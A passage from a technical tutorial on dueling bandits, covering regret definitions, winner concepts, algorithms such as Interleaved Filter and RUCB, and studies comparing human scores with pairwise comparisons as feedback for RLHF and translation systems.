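$$R_T^{\text{strong}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\Delta_{*a_t} + \Delta_{*b_t}\right), \qquad R_T^{\text{weak}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(\Delta_{*a_t}, \Delta_{*b_t}\right).$$

Strong regret adds the gaps of both arms in a duel, while weak regret counts only the gap of the better arm. Some later papers define strong regret as the average or maximum of the two gaps instead of their sum, which changes the total by at most a factor of two. In the router example, where A is the best answer, one duel adds the following amounts of regret.

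| Duel | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.10 | 0 |
| A against C | 0.25 | 0 |
| B against B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B against C | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Strong regret suits a search engine that mixes two rankings, because the user has to go through results from both. Weak regret suits a system whose users can ignore the worse answer and act on the better one.

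In an ordinary bandit problem, the reward the learner observes is also the reward that counts toward regret. When the feedback is a comparison, the learner observes only which option won, and that does not determine the regret. A duel between B and C adds 0.35 to strong regret whichever of them wins, and its result contains no information about how far either falls short of A. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2018) makes this separation explicit in a model where each option has a hidden value to the user. The learner earns the average value of the two options it shows but observes only the user's choice.

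In the extreme case, a dueling learner compares A with itself. This adds no regret but yields no information, because the choice between two identical answers is random. The learner therefore has to show an arm other than its best one to learn anything. An ordinary learner that always shows A still measures A, so if a firmware update makes A useless, A's average starts to fall. A dueling learner that always compares A with itself would keep recording wins half the time after the update.

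Under weak regret this conflict nearly disappears, because comparing A with any other arm adds no regret. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a method that takes advantage of this, called Winner Stays, in which the winner of each duel goes on to face another arm. The method's expected weak regret stays below a fixed bound however long it runs, while strong regret must grow with the logarithm of T.

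### The Bradley–Terry model

A learner can save many duels if the winning probabilities follow a pattern. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF also uses, gives each arm a reward $r_i$ and assumes that

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}.$$

The router matrix fits this model with rewards of 1.10 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. Their exponentials are 3, 2 and 1, so A beats B with probability 3/5, A beats C with probability 3/4, and B beats C with probability 2/3. The odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 3 to 2 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 3 to 1. A learner can calculate the third odds from the first two without any duels between A and C.

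The formula depends only on the differences between rewards. If every reward rises by 10, to 11.10, 10.69 and 10, the winning probabilities stay the same, so no number of duels can distinguish the two sets of rewards. Comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant. That is enough to pick the best answer but not to tell whether it is any good, because three useless answers can have the same preference matrix as three excellent ones.

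In this model, a large difference between two answers means that people nearly always prefer the same one. That answer isn't necessarily much more valuable. If 95% of users prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the two versions are 2.9 apart in the model, much further apart than A and C.

Yue and colleagues assumed a consistent ordering of the arms and two properties that follow from the Bradley–Terry model, but not the model itself. When arm $i$ is better than $j$ and $j$ is better than $k$, strong stochastic transitivity requires the gap between $i$ and $k$ to be at least as large as either of the other two gaps, and the stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than their sum. In the router example, the gap between A and C is 0.25, which is more than the larger of the other two gaps (0.17) and less than their sum (0.27). Both properties also hold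 if each arm's quality is normally distributed and the higher draw wins.

### What counts as the best arm

An ordinary bandit problem always has an arm with the highest mean, but a preference matrix may have no obvious best arm. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. B is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average winning rate against the others, because its average is (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70, compared with 0.55 for A and 0.25 for C.

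No set of Bradley–Terry rewards can produce this matrix, because A would have to beat C more often than B does. If the model were fitted anyway to equal numbers of duels for each pair, it would give B the highest reward, because the fit matches each arm's total number of wins and B has the most.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for the Condorcet winner. They reason that users choosing between A and B prefer A, so it does not matter how the two perform against other arms. The Borda winner also depends on which other arms are available. If the developers drop C, B's average falls to 0.45 and A becomes the Borda winner too, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. But A's advantage over B is slight, and B beats C far more reliably than A does. The Borda winner makes sense if the other arms represent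 what users would otherwise get.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose that 30% of users rank the answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 10% rank them B, A, C. Each user is consistent, but A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, so every answer loses to another.

One response is to choose a Copeland winner, an arm that beats the largest number of others. At least one always exists. In this cycle each answer beats one other, so all three tie. Counting wins ignores their margins, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a probability near one half can alter the ranking, so determining the ranking may take an enormous number of duels.

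The von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities for choosing among the arms. An arm drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent. For the cycle, the probabilities are 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. Against B, for example, this mixture wins with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.5. John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a mixture exists for every preference matrix.

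| Winner | 55%, 55% and 95% example | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Condorcet** | A | none |
| **Borda** | B (0.70) | B (0.55) |
| **Copeland** | A | A, B and C tie |
| **von Neumann** | always A | A half the time, B and C a quarter each |

How often the definitions disagree depends on the application. Zoghi and colleagues studied 64 simple rules for ranking documents, using simulated clicks to decide the duels. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of these rules had a Condorcet winner. A consistent ordering of all the arms quickly became rare as the subsets grew, because a single cycle rules it out. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018) later studied a different collection of problems and found realistic cases in which a Condorcet winner also became much less likely as the number of arms increased.

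### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues solved their version of the problem by exploring first and then committing, as in an ordinary bandit problem. Their method, Interleaved Filter, keeps one arm as the current candidate and tests it against all the others in parallel. It works as follows:

1. Set $\delta = 1/(TK^2)$ and pick a candidate at random.
2. Hold one duel between the candidate and each remaining arm, and update the candidate's share of wins against each.
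3. After $t$ duels with an arm, put a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/t}$ on either side of the candidate's share. If the whole interval lies above one half, remove that arm.
4. If the whole interval lies below one half for some arm, that arm replaces the candidate. Remove the old candidate, along with every arm it was ahead of, and start all counts again from zero.
5. Return to step 2 until only one arm is left. Match that arm against itself for the rest of the run.

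With T = 10,000 and K = 3, $1/\delta$ is 90,000 and its logarithm is 11.4. If the method starts with A in the router example, it removes C when the margin shrinks to the gap of 0.25, after 11.4/0.25² ≈ 180 duels, and B when the margin shrinks to the gap of 0.1, after 11.4/0.1² ≈ 1,140 duels. The strong regret is about 180 × 0.25 + 1,140 × 0.1 ≈ 160, and the other 8,700 or so rounds add no regret. The weak regret is zero because A takes part in every duel.

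Starting from C gives a strong regret of about 220, since A needs only 180 duels to replace C. Starting from B gives the highest regret, about 260. B takes about 410 duels to remove C, each adding 0.35 to the regret, and then remains the candidate until A beats it.

The small value of $\delta$ makes the learner unlikely to remove the best arm by mistake. By the same inequality that underlies UCB1, the true probability lies outside the margin with probability at most $2\delta^2$ at any one check. Across at most $K^2$ pairings, the overall chance of removing the best arm is at most $1/T$. Such a mistake could make the learner lose reward in every later round, but because its probability is at most $1/T$, it adds only a constant to the expected regret.

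Step 4 contains a shortcut. Suppose the candidate is ahead of an arm, but not by enough to be sure, when a third arm defeats the candidate and replaces it. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the new candidate is very likely better than the arm that was behind. Without this shortcut, Yue and colleagues could only prove a regret bound of order $K \log K \log T$ divided by the smallest gap between the best arm and another. The shortcut removes the $\log K$ factor from that bound.

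A knockout tournament can have very high regret. If two poor arms are almost equal, finding the better one takes many duels, and each duel adds a lot of regret. Interleaved Filter avoids this by running a candidate's tests side by side and abandoning the others as soon as one strong arm beats the candidate.

The shortcut can also cause errors when the assumptions fail. In the example where A wins 55% of its duels and B beats C 95% of the time, if C is the first candidate, B defeats it after about 57 duels. In roughly one run in five, C is ahead of A by chance at that point, and the method removes A, the Condorcet winner, despite a guaranteed error rate of 1 in 10,000.

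In the cycle, Interleaved Filter's result depends on the starting arm. It almost always returns C if it starts with A, A if it starts with B, and B if it starts with C. Each run ends normally with one arm left, so a developer would have to compare runs with different starting arms to notice the problem.

### Relative upper confidence bounds

Zoghi and colleagues developed a method, called RUCB, that needs neither a consistent ordering nor the length of the run. It assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. RUCB applies the idea behind UCB1 to winning probabilities. If arms $i$ and $j$ have met $n_{ij}$ times by round $t$ and $i$ has won a share $\hat p_{ij}$ of those duels, the optimistic estimate is

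$$u_{ij} = \hat p_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}, \qquad u_{ii} = \frac{1}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant above one half. Pairs that have never met get a high value. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the arms that could still be the Condorcet winner, meaning those with $u_{ij} \ge 1/2$ against every other arm. Pick one of them at random as the champion $c$. If there are none, pick any arm at random.
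2. Pick as the challenger the arm $j$ with the highest $u_{jc}$, which is the arm with the best optimistic chance of beating the champion.
3. Hold the duel and update the counts.

Suppose that each pair of router answers has been compared 50 times. A has won 30 duels against B and 38 against C, and B has won 33 against C. With $\alpha$ = 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, the bonus after 150 rounds is about 0.23. C's optimistic chance against A is 0.24 + 0.23 = 0.47, which rules it out as champion and leaves A and B. If RUCB picks A as champion, the challenger is B, whose optimistic chance is 0.63. If it picks B, the challenger is A, at 0.83. Either way, the next duel is between the two answers that could still be the best.

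The champion can face itself only when every other arm's optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the champion is at most one half. At round 10,000, this requires about 470 duels between A and B and about 75 between A and C. The bonus grows slowly with $t$, so RUCB still returns to these pairs occasionally, but duels of A against itself should take up a growing share of the rounds. If the preferences form a cycle, that share never keeps growing, because some other arm always beats the champion. A lack of self-duels late in a long run is therefore a sign that there may be no Condorcet winner.

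Zoghi and colleagues compared RUCB with Condorcet SAVAGE, a method that compares pairs at random and drops arms that clearly lose. They drew sets of 16, 32 and 64 document rankers, estimated each winning probability from 4,000 simulated comparisons, and ran each method 100 times for up to 4.5 million rounds. RUCB's final regret was a tenth to a fifth of SAVAGE's, and it reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time.

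The first regret bound for RUCB grew with $K^2 \log T$, the rate expected if the learner had to settle every pair. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) note in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* that a revised RUCB with an extra random step reduced this to $K \log T$. For problems without a Condorcet winner, the later Copeland paper adapted RUCB to count how many opponents each arm might beat. The adapted method then tests the arm with the highest optimistic count against opponents whose result is still uncertain.

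### Reusing ordinary bandit methods

Another approach is to give an existing bandit method the results of duels as rewards. What the method learns depends on how the learner picks the opponent and turns duels into a reward. If the chosen arm duels a random opponent once and a win counts as a reward of 1, the arm's mean reward is its average winning rate, and the method looks for the Borda winner. If the two arms keep dueling until it is clear which is better, and only that result counts as the reward, the method looks for the Copeland winner. This second scheme wastes duels when the two arms are nearly equal.

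Ailon and colleagues wanted to find the right winner and keep regret low, so they could not keep drawing random opponents. They assumed that each arm has a hidden value between 0 and 1 and that an arm with value $u$ beats one with value $v$ with probability $(1 + u - v)/2$. In the router example, this rule describes a user who prefers the answer that helped and tosses a coin if both or neither did. If A, B and C have success rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, A beats B 55% of the time and C 70% of the time, and B beats C 65% of the time.

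Their three methods treat each duel as a meeting between a left arm and a right arm.

**Doubler** divides the run into periods, each twice as long as the one before. In every period, an ordinary bandit method chooses the right arm and gets a reward of 1 when that arm wins. Doubler draws the left arm at random from the right arms chosen in the previous period. The left arm's distribution stays fixed within a period, so choosing the right arm is an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means. For instance, if the left arm is always C, the means of A, B and C are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50. Restarting the bandit method each period adds a factor of $\log T$ to the regret when the method is UCB. Doubler also works with infinitely many arms.

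**MultiSBM** keeps a separate bandit method for each arm. The previous right arm becomes the new left arm, and its bandit method chooses the new right arm. Each method always has the same left arm, so its means are fixed too. Ailon and colleagues proved that in long runs the total regret is of the same order as that of one UCB method, rather than K times as large. A good right arm becomes the next left arm, so the best arm's method soon makes most of the choices. The proof needs a version of UCB with a slightly larger bonus, which makes runs with many bad choices rarer.

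**Sparring** uses just two bandit methods, each choosing one of the two arms to compare. The method that chose the winning arm gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. An arm's mean reward isn't fixed for either method, because the other is also learning. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for ordinary stochastic methods here, and they suggested that both might get stuck on poor arms.

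They compared all three with Interleaved Filter and a later elimination method, using six arms in 16 scenarios and averaging over 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds. Fifteen scenarios combined five sets of hidden values with three rules for turning values into winning probabilities. The other used a preference matrix from a working search engine. Sparring had the lowest regret in every scenario. MultiSBM and Interleaved Filter came next, and MultiSBM was better in many scenarios.

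Sparring performed best, although it had no proof. None of the 16 scenarios contained a cycle, so the results are not evidence about how it behaves when preferences are inconsistent. For that case, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a modified form with theoretical support. It runs two copies of Exp3, a bandit method that does not assume fixed means, against each other and drops weak arms along the way. Its regret relative to the von Neumann winner grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$.

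### What comparisons cost

With a consistent ordering, dueling bandits are about as hard as ordinary ones. Yue and colleagues proved that the regret of Interleaved Filter is at most of order

$$\frac{K \log T}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best arm and another, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. UCB1's guarantee has the same form. Ailon and colleagues give a general reason why comparisons cannot be cheaper. Anyone with a dueling method can use it on an ordinary bandit problem by trying both arms and letting their rewards decide the duel. The regret at most doubles, so a dueling method that was much better than the Lai–Robbins limit would lead to an ordinary method that was too.

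The constant factor is worse, however. Komiyama and colleagues found the exact limit for long runs. With regret measured as the average of the two gaps, it is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{i \ne *}\ \min_{j:\,p_{ij}<1/2}\ \frac{\Delta_{*i} + \Delta_{*j}}{2\,\mathrm{kl}(p_{ij}, 1/2)}.$$

To rule out arm $i$, the learner has to establish that some arm $j$ beats it. The minimum corresponds to the opponent $j$ for which this takes the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues also built a method that reaches the limit, and showed that knowing in advance that the arms have a consistent order would not lower the limit.

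The coin-toss rule lets us compare the two kinds of feedback in the same units. When users mark single answers, the unavoidable loss in the router example is about $5.6\ln T$ helpful marks. When they only compare answers, A beats B 55% of the time, and a method that assumes only a consistent ordering needs about $200\ln T$ duels between them instead of $44\ln T$ trials of B. The loss, averaged over the two answers shown, is then about $12.4\ln T$, a little over twice the loss with single marks. If people judged small differences more reliably side by side than one at a time, comparisons could easily have the smaller loss.

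The Condorcet winner is usually, but not always, the best opponent for ruling out an arm. In an example from Komiyama and colleagues, A is the Condorcet winner and beats B, C and D 60% of the time each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B 90% of the time. Matching C against B rules out C with the least regret. Although both arms are inferior to A, this takes so few comparisons that the total regret is about nine times lower than with A as the opponent.

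Regret grows more sharply when the target is the Borda winner. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) proved in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that it is at least of order $K/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap in average winning rates. Suppose that A and B beat each other equally often, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C only 80% of the time. Only duels against C can show that A has the higher average. The learner must therefore keep choosing C even though it already knows that C is poor, and each of these duels adds a substantial amount of regret, which does not shrink with $\Delta$. It needs about $1/\Delta^2$ of them, so halving the gap quadruples the regret, compared with only doubling it in an ordinary bandit problem.

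Saha and colleagues found a similar penalty when the preference matrix can change arbitrarily from round to round.

| Setting | Ordinary bandit | Dueling bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, consistent ordering | $K\log T/\Delta$ | $K\log T/\Delta$ |
| Borda winner with a steady gap | $K/\Delta$, apart from logarithms | $K/\Delta^2$, apart from logarithms |
| Borda winner, arbitrary changes | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms |

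For three arms and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions in the last row are about 170 and 670, leaving out constants.

### Finding a Condorcet winner with the fewest duels

In best-arm identification, every duel counts the same, however poor its two arms are. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) studies how many duels a learner needs to identify the Condorcet winner with an error probability of at most $\delta$, assuming only that one exists.

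The direct way is to show that the winner beats every other arm. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes

$$\ln(1/\delta)\sum_{i\ne *}\frac{1}{\Delta_{*i}^2}$$

duels. The alternative is to show that every other arm loses to something. If arm $i$ loses to some opponent by a gap of $g_i$, confirming that loss takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/g_i^2$ duels. The learner also has to find such an opponent. If $s_i$ of the K arms beat arm $i$ by at least $g_i$, the search takes about $K/(s_i g_i^2)$ duels, and for the hardest arm this cost also grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$. A less demanding choice of $g_i$ makes opponents easier to find but their victories slower to confirm.

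In the four-armed example, the direct way takes about $300\ln(1/\delta)$ duels because A beats each of the others by only 0.1. B, C and D each lose to another arm by 0.4, and confirming all three losses takes only about $19\ln(1/\delta)$ duels. With an error probability of 5%, the direct way takes about 900 duels and the alternative about 200, including the search. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so they indicate only the relative scale.

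Saad and colleagues' method can be used without knowing in advance which way takes fewer comparisons. In each round, it searches for a strong opponent for every remaining arm and estimates how well that arm does against the harder opponents among those left. It combines the two results into a score and removes the lowest-scoring eighth of the arms. When one arm is left, the method checks whether the evidence is strong enough, and if not, it starts again with twice as many comparisons. Saad and colleagues proved that no method can improve on theirs by more than logarithmic factors on the hardest arrangements of such gaps.

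In the simulations, one arm beat all the others by at least a set margin. Among the other arms, 30% of the pairs had a clear winner and the rest were evenly matched. With 64 arms and gaps of 0.2 to 0.45 in the clear pairs, the new method needed fewer duels than MidSearch, which uses the direct approach. Explore–Verify, an older method that searches for strong opponents, became competitive at that size as those gaps grew. In a larger test, the winner's margin was at least 0.3 and the gaps in the clear pairs were 0.4. As the number of arms rose from 100 to 900, the number of duels needed grew much faster for Explore–Verify than for the new method.

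Comparing the other arms with each other helps only when some of them lose more heavily to each other than to the winner. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out, since it makes every arm's heaviest loss the one to the winner. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, so if people's preferences follow it, comparing arms directly with the winner is already the best method, up to logarithmic factors.

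## Asking people for scores or for comparisons

Before collecting judgments, developers have to decide whether to ask for scores or comparisons. A score for a single answer, such as a mark of 0 or 1 or a rating of one to five stars, is a reward, so an ordinary bandit method like UCB1 can use it directly. A comparison needs a dueling method or a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons, since A beats B if A got four stars and B got three, but not the reverse. These points favor scores, so the case for comparisons depends on people being better at comparing than at scoring.

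### How many judgments A and B need

Suppose a company wants to know which of the router answers A and B is better, and accepts a 5% chance that the worse one comes out ahead. If users mark single answers as helpful or not, at the true rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the number of marks it needs for each answer is

$$n = 1.645^2 \times \frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 120,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. If users instead compare the two answers and choose A with probability $p$, the number of comparisons is

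$$n = 1.645^2 \times \frac{p(1-p)}{(p - 1/2)^2}.$$

| Share of users who choose A | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 73% | about 10 |

Success rates of 0.7 for answer A and 0.6 for answer B do not determine how often people choose A. Users who choose the answer that worked, and toss a coin if both or neither did, will choose A 55% of the time. Network engineers who can see that B does not apply to this router might choose A far more often, while beginners might barely be able to tell the two answers apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A 52.5% of the time corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1, and choosing it 73% of the time corresponds to a difference of 1.

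Scoring takes about 240 marks, so comparisons need fewer judgments if people choose A more than about 55% of the time. If a comparison takes twice as long because the user reads two answers, people must choose A more than 57% of the time for comparisons to save time. Developers can only find out how well people can tell the answers apart by asking them to judge.

### Experiments with crowd workers

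*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each experiment had 100 workers. In one version of the task, workers typed in a number for each item. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. Shah and colleagues then converted the scores into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way in both versions.

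| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
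| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing did better in every row, by 2 to 29 percentage points. If people compared two items by first scoring each one mentally, the converted scores should have been just as accurate as the direct comparisons. Comparing was also faster, probably in part because workers had fewer answers to give.

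A comparison contains less information than a pair of scores, which matters when estimating amounts. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers each from the scoring and comparison groups and combined the answers within each group. For distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 versus 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had only a small advantage per judgment, the errors were about equal (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks where this could be tested.

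The 2014 paper's theoretical analysis assumes a fixed amount of random noise in each judgment. With $d$ items and $n$ judgments, the average squared error is then proportional to $d/n$ for both formats, so the better format depends on the noise and not on the number of items or judgments. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a similar rule. However, the 2014 paper's upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so the theory can't determine which format is better over a wide range of noise levels. The more useful practical advice is to collect a few judgments in each format on items whose true values are known, measure the noise, and then choose.

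### Rating translations

Judging translations is closer to the task people do in RLHF than estimating distances is, because a sentence can have several good translations. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two formats from the collection of judgments to the finished translation system. They took 800 English translations of sentences from German talks, two for each sentence. Sixteen people scored the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the two versions or stated no preference. All were university students with a good command of both languages. Some items were repeated to check whether each rater judged them consistently.

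The agreement figures below are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Five-point scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| The same, with standardized scores | 0.282 | not possible |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Agreement among the most consistent raters | 0.506 (8 raters, standardized) | 0.391 (5 raters) |

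Scores and comparisons were about equally unreliable. Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Standardizing the scores raised agreement significantly. Standardizing means subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, so that a lenient rater's 4 and a strict rater's 3 can count the same. Comparisons can't be corrected this way, and raters who faced two similarly bad translations could not report that both were bad.

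Kreutzer and colleagues next trained a reward estimator on each kind of judgment, using regression for the scores and the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons. They tested how well each estimator's rewards for 1,314 new translations correlated in rank with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human reference translation. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.219 for the estimator trained on scores and 0.131 for the one trained on comparisons. When they used the estimators to train a translation system, its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the estimator trained on scores and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons.

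The small number of scores limited the results more than human noise did. An estimator trained on the same number of exact, computer-generated scores reached 28.2, only 0.1 more than with human scores, whereas training with unlimited exact rewards reached 32.5. The test slightly favored scoring, because 800 translations make 800 items to score but only 400 pairs. However, the researchers had picked pairs of similar length and clearly different quality, which should have made comparing easier. The result is good evidence that scores can be the better training signal when the raters are few, careful and known individually.

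### Star ratings and clicks

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied about 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to 69,412 product titles, machine-translated from English into Spanish. Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings (−0.05). The annotators did not agree well with each other either. One title, for a packet of bean seeds, got one star from users and an average of 4.66 from the annotators.

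Training directly on the ratings failed. The translation system's BLEU score fell from 28.38 to 28.19, and it fell to exactly the same score when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Training on only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing product titles rather than from the ratings. Without the shuffled and random versions, the researchers could easily have credited the users' ratings with a gain of six points.

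Shoppers may have been rating the product, its photograph or the delivery rather than the translation. Averaging reduces random error, but if most shoppers give low marks to a well-translated title because the product is disappointing, more ratings only make the wrong estimate more precise. The experiment had no comparison group, so it shows that these scores were useless but not that comparisons from the same shoppers would have been better.

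An indirect signal did help. The researchers collected 164,065 cases in which a user searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, and rewarded translations for containing the user's search words. The share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose to 68%, from 63% for the best system trained without this reward. A user looking for a bicycle lock has a reason to click on the right title but gains nothing by rating a translation accurately.

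Clicks can also serve as comparisons, as in the search-engine problem that led Yue and colleagues to dueling bandits. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested this on a working search engine for scientific papers. They made its rankings worse in several steps, so they knew the correct order of quality, and checked which measures of user behavior could recover it. None of eight absolute measures, such as the number of clicks or the share of searches without a click, did so reliably, but interleaving did. In one version of interleaving, the engine builds a single list by taking results alternately from two rankings, and each click counts for the ranking that supplied the result.

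The number of clicks depends heavily on the user and the query. An interleaved list shows results from both rankings to the same user for the same query, so differences between users and queries cancel out. A chatbot cannot mix two answers this way, and a user who has to read two complete answers notices the extra work.

### Biased scores and biased comparisons

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how such biases affect a learner that works from a fixed set of past judgments. The paper models a person's average score for an answer as an increasing function $\bar h(r)$ of the answer's true reward $r$. The person still puts the answers in the right order on average, but stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. In the paper's main example, $\bar h(r) = r^2$.

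Two poor answers with true rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 then get average scores of 0.04 and 0.01. The gap falls from 0.1 to 0.03, and detecting it takes about eleven times as many scores if the noise stays the same. For A and B, the same bias widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.13. In the worst case, the expected loss from relying on $n$ scores falls only in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many scores. With comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model without bias, the loss falls in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

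This result is about rates, and the constants are less favorable to comparisons. The guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt–response combinations. With 100 combinations and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is about 22,000.

More importantly, the advantage of comparisons comes from assuming that only scores are biased. Ji and colleagues also consider comparisons in which people apply the Bradley–Terry rule to the same distorted rewards $\bar h(r)$. For two answers with rewards between 0 and 1, they conclude that scoring then needs fewer judgments as long as the variance of a single score is at most 4. Under the approximation used earlier for A and B, the limit is nearer 1 when the answers are close, but a mark that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, well below both limits. The router example, for instance, needed 240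 marks or 1,080 comparisons.

Ji and colleagues infer from the success of systems trained on comparisons, such as InstructGPT, that human comparisons are probably less biased than human scores. This is plausible, and the crowd experiments support it. But the success of these systems does not show how well they would have done with scores, and in the translation study scores did better. Their model also excludes biases that change the order of the answers. If people prefer long answers to correct ones, both scores and comparisons will favor the wrong answer.

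### Scores and comparisons for language models

Ratings and comparisons of the same language model responses often disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of them. The ratings and the choice disagreed in about 59% of 500 pairs, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both formats produced a winner in about 41% of the pairs, and in a third of those the winners differed. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the one with denser content, while those who rated that response individually marked it down for being dense.

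It is hard to test which format trains a better model, because the result can depend on the format used in the test. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and had each pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. GPT-3.5 supplied the training judgments, but people judged the selected responses against those of an older model. When people compared responses, the selection based on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the one based on ratings 39.2%, against 33.9% for a response picked at random. When people gave ratings, the two selections were nearly tied, with the one based on ratings slightly ahead. In both tests, the reward model trained on the test's format did better, so a developer who tests only with comparisons will tend to conclude that comparisons are the better training data.

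Recent figures suggest that agreement depends more on the question than on the format. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When the same person rated a pair twice, the two ratings differed by a third of a point or less on average, so the raters seem to have had steady but different standards. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports agreement of 0.807 when responses were scored for harmfulness. An AI judge in the same study ordered the responses about as people did but placed them differently on the scale. A constant shift of that kind cancels out when researchers use only the differences between scores, and it doesn't affect comparisons for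 the same reason.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) states that most training methods still use pairs of responses, and argues for having people rank several at once. Ranking four responses yields six pairs from one task, but these pairs are not independent, because misreading one response can affect three of them.

Training a language model requires information about how much better one answer is than another, and collecting more comparisons cannot supply it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only win-or-lose comparisons can always find the best model. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of its answers to two other prompts. Comparisons favor the style improvements two to one. This problem cannot arise in a k-armed bandit, because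 there is only one prompt and the best arm is best however small its lead. Nor can it arise in a contextual bandit if the learner can pick the best arm for every context. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving its answer to one can worsen its answer to another, and training has to balance these effects.

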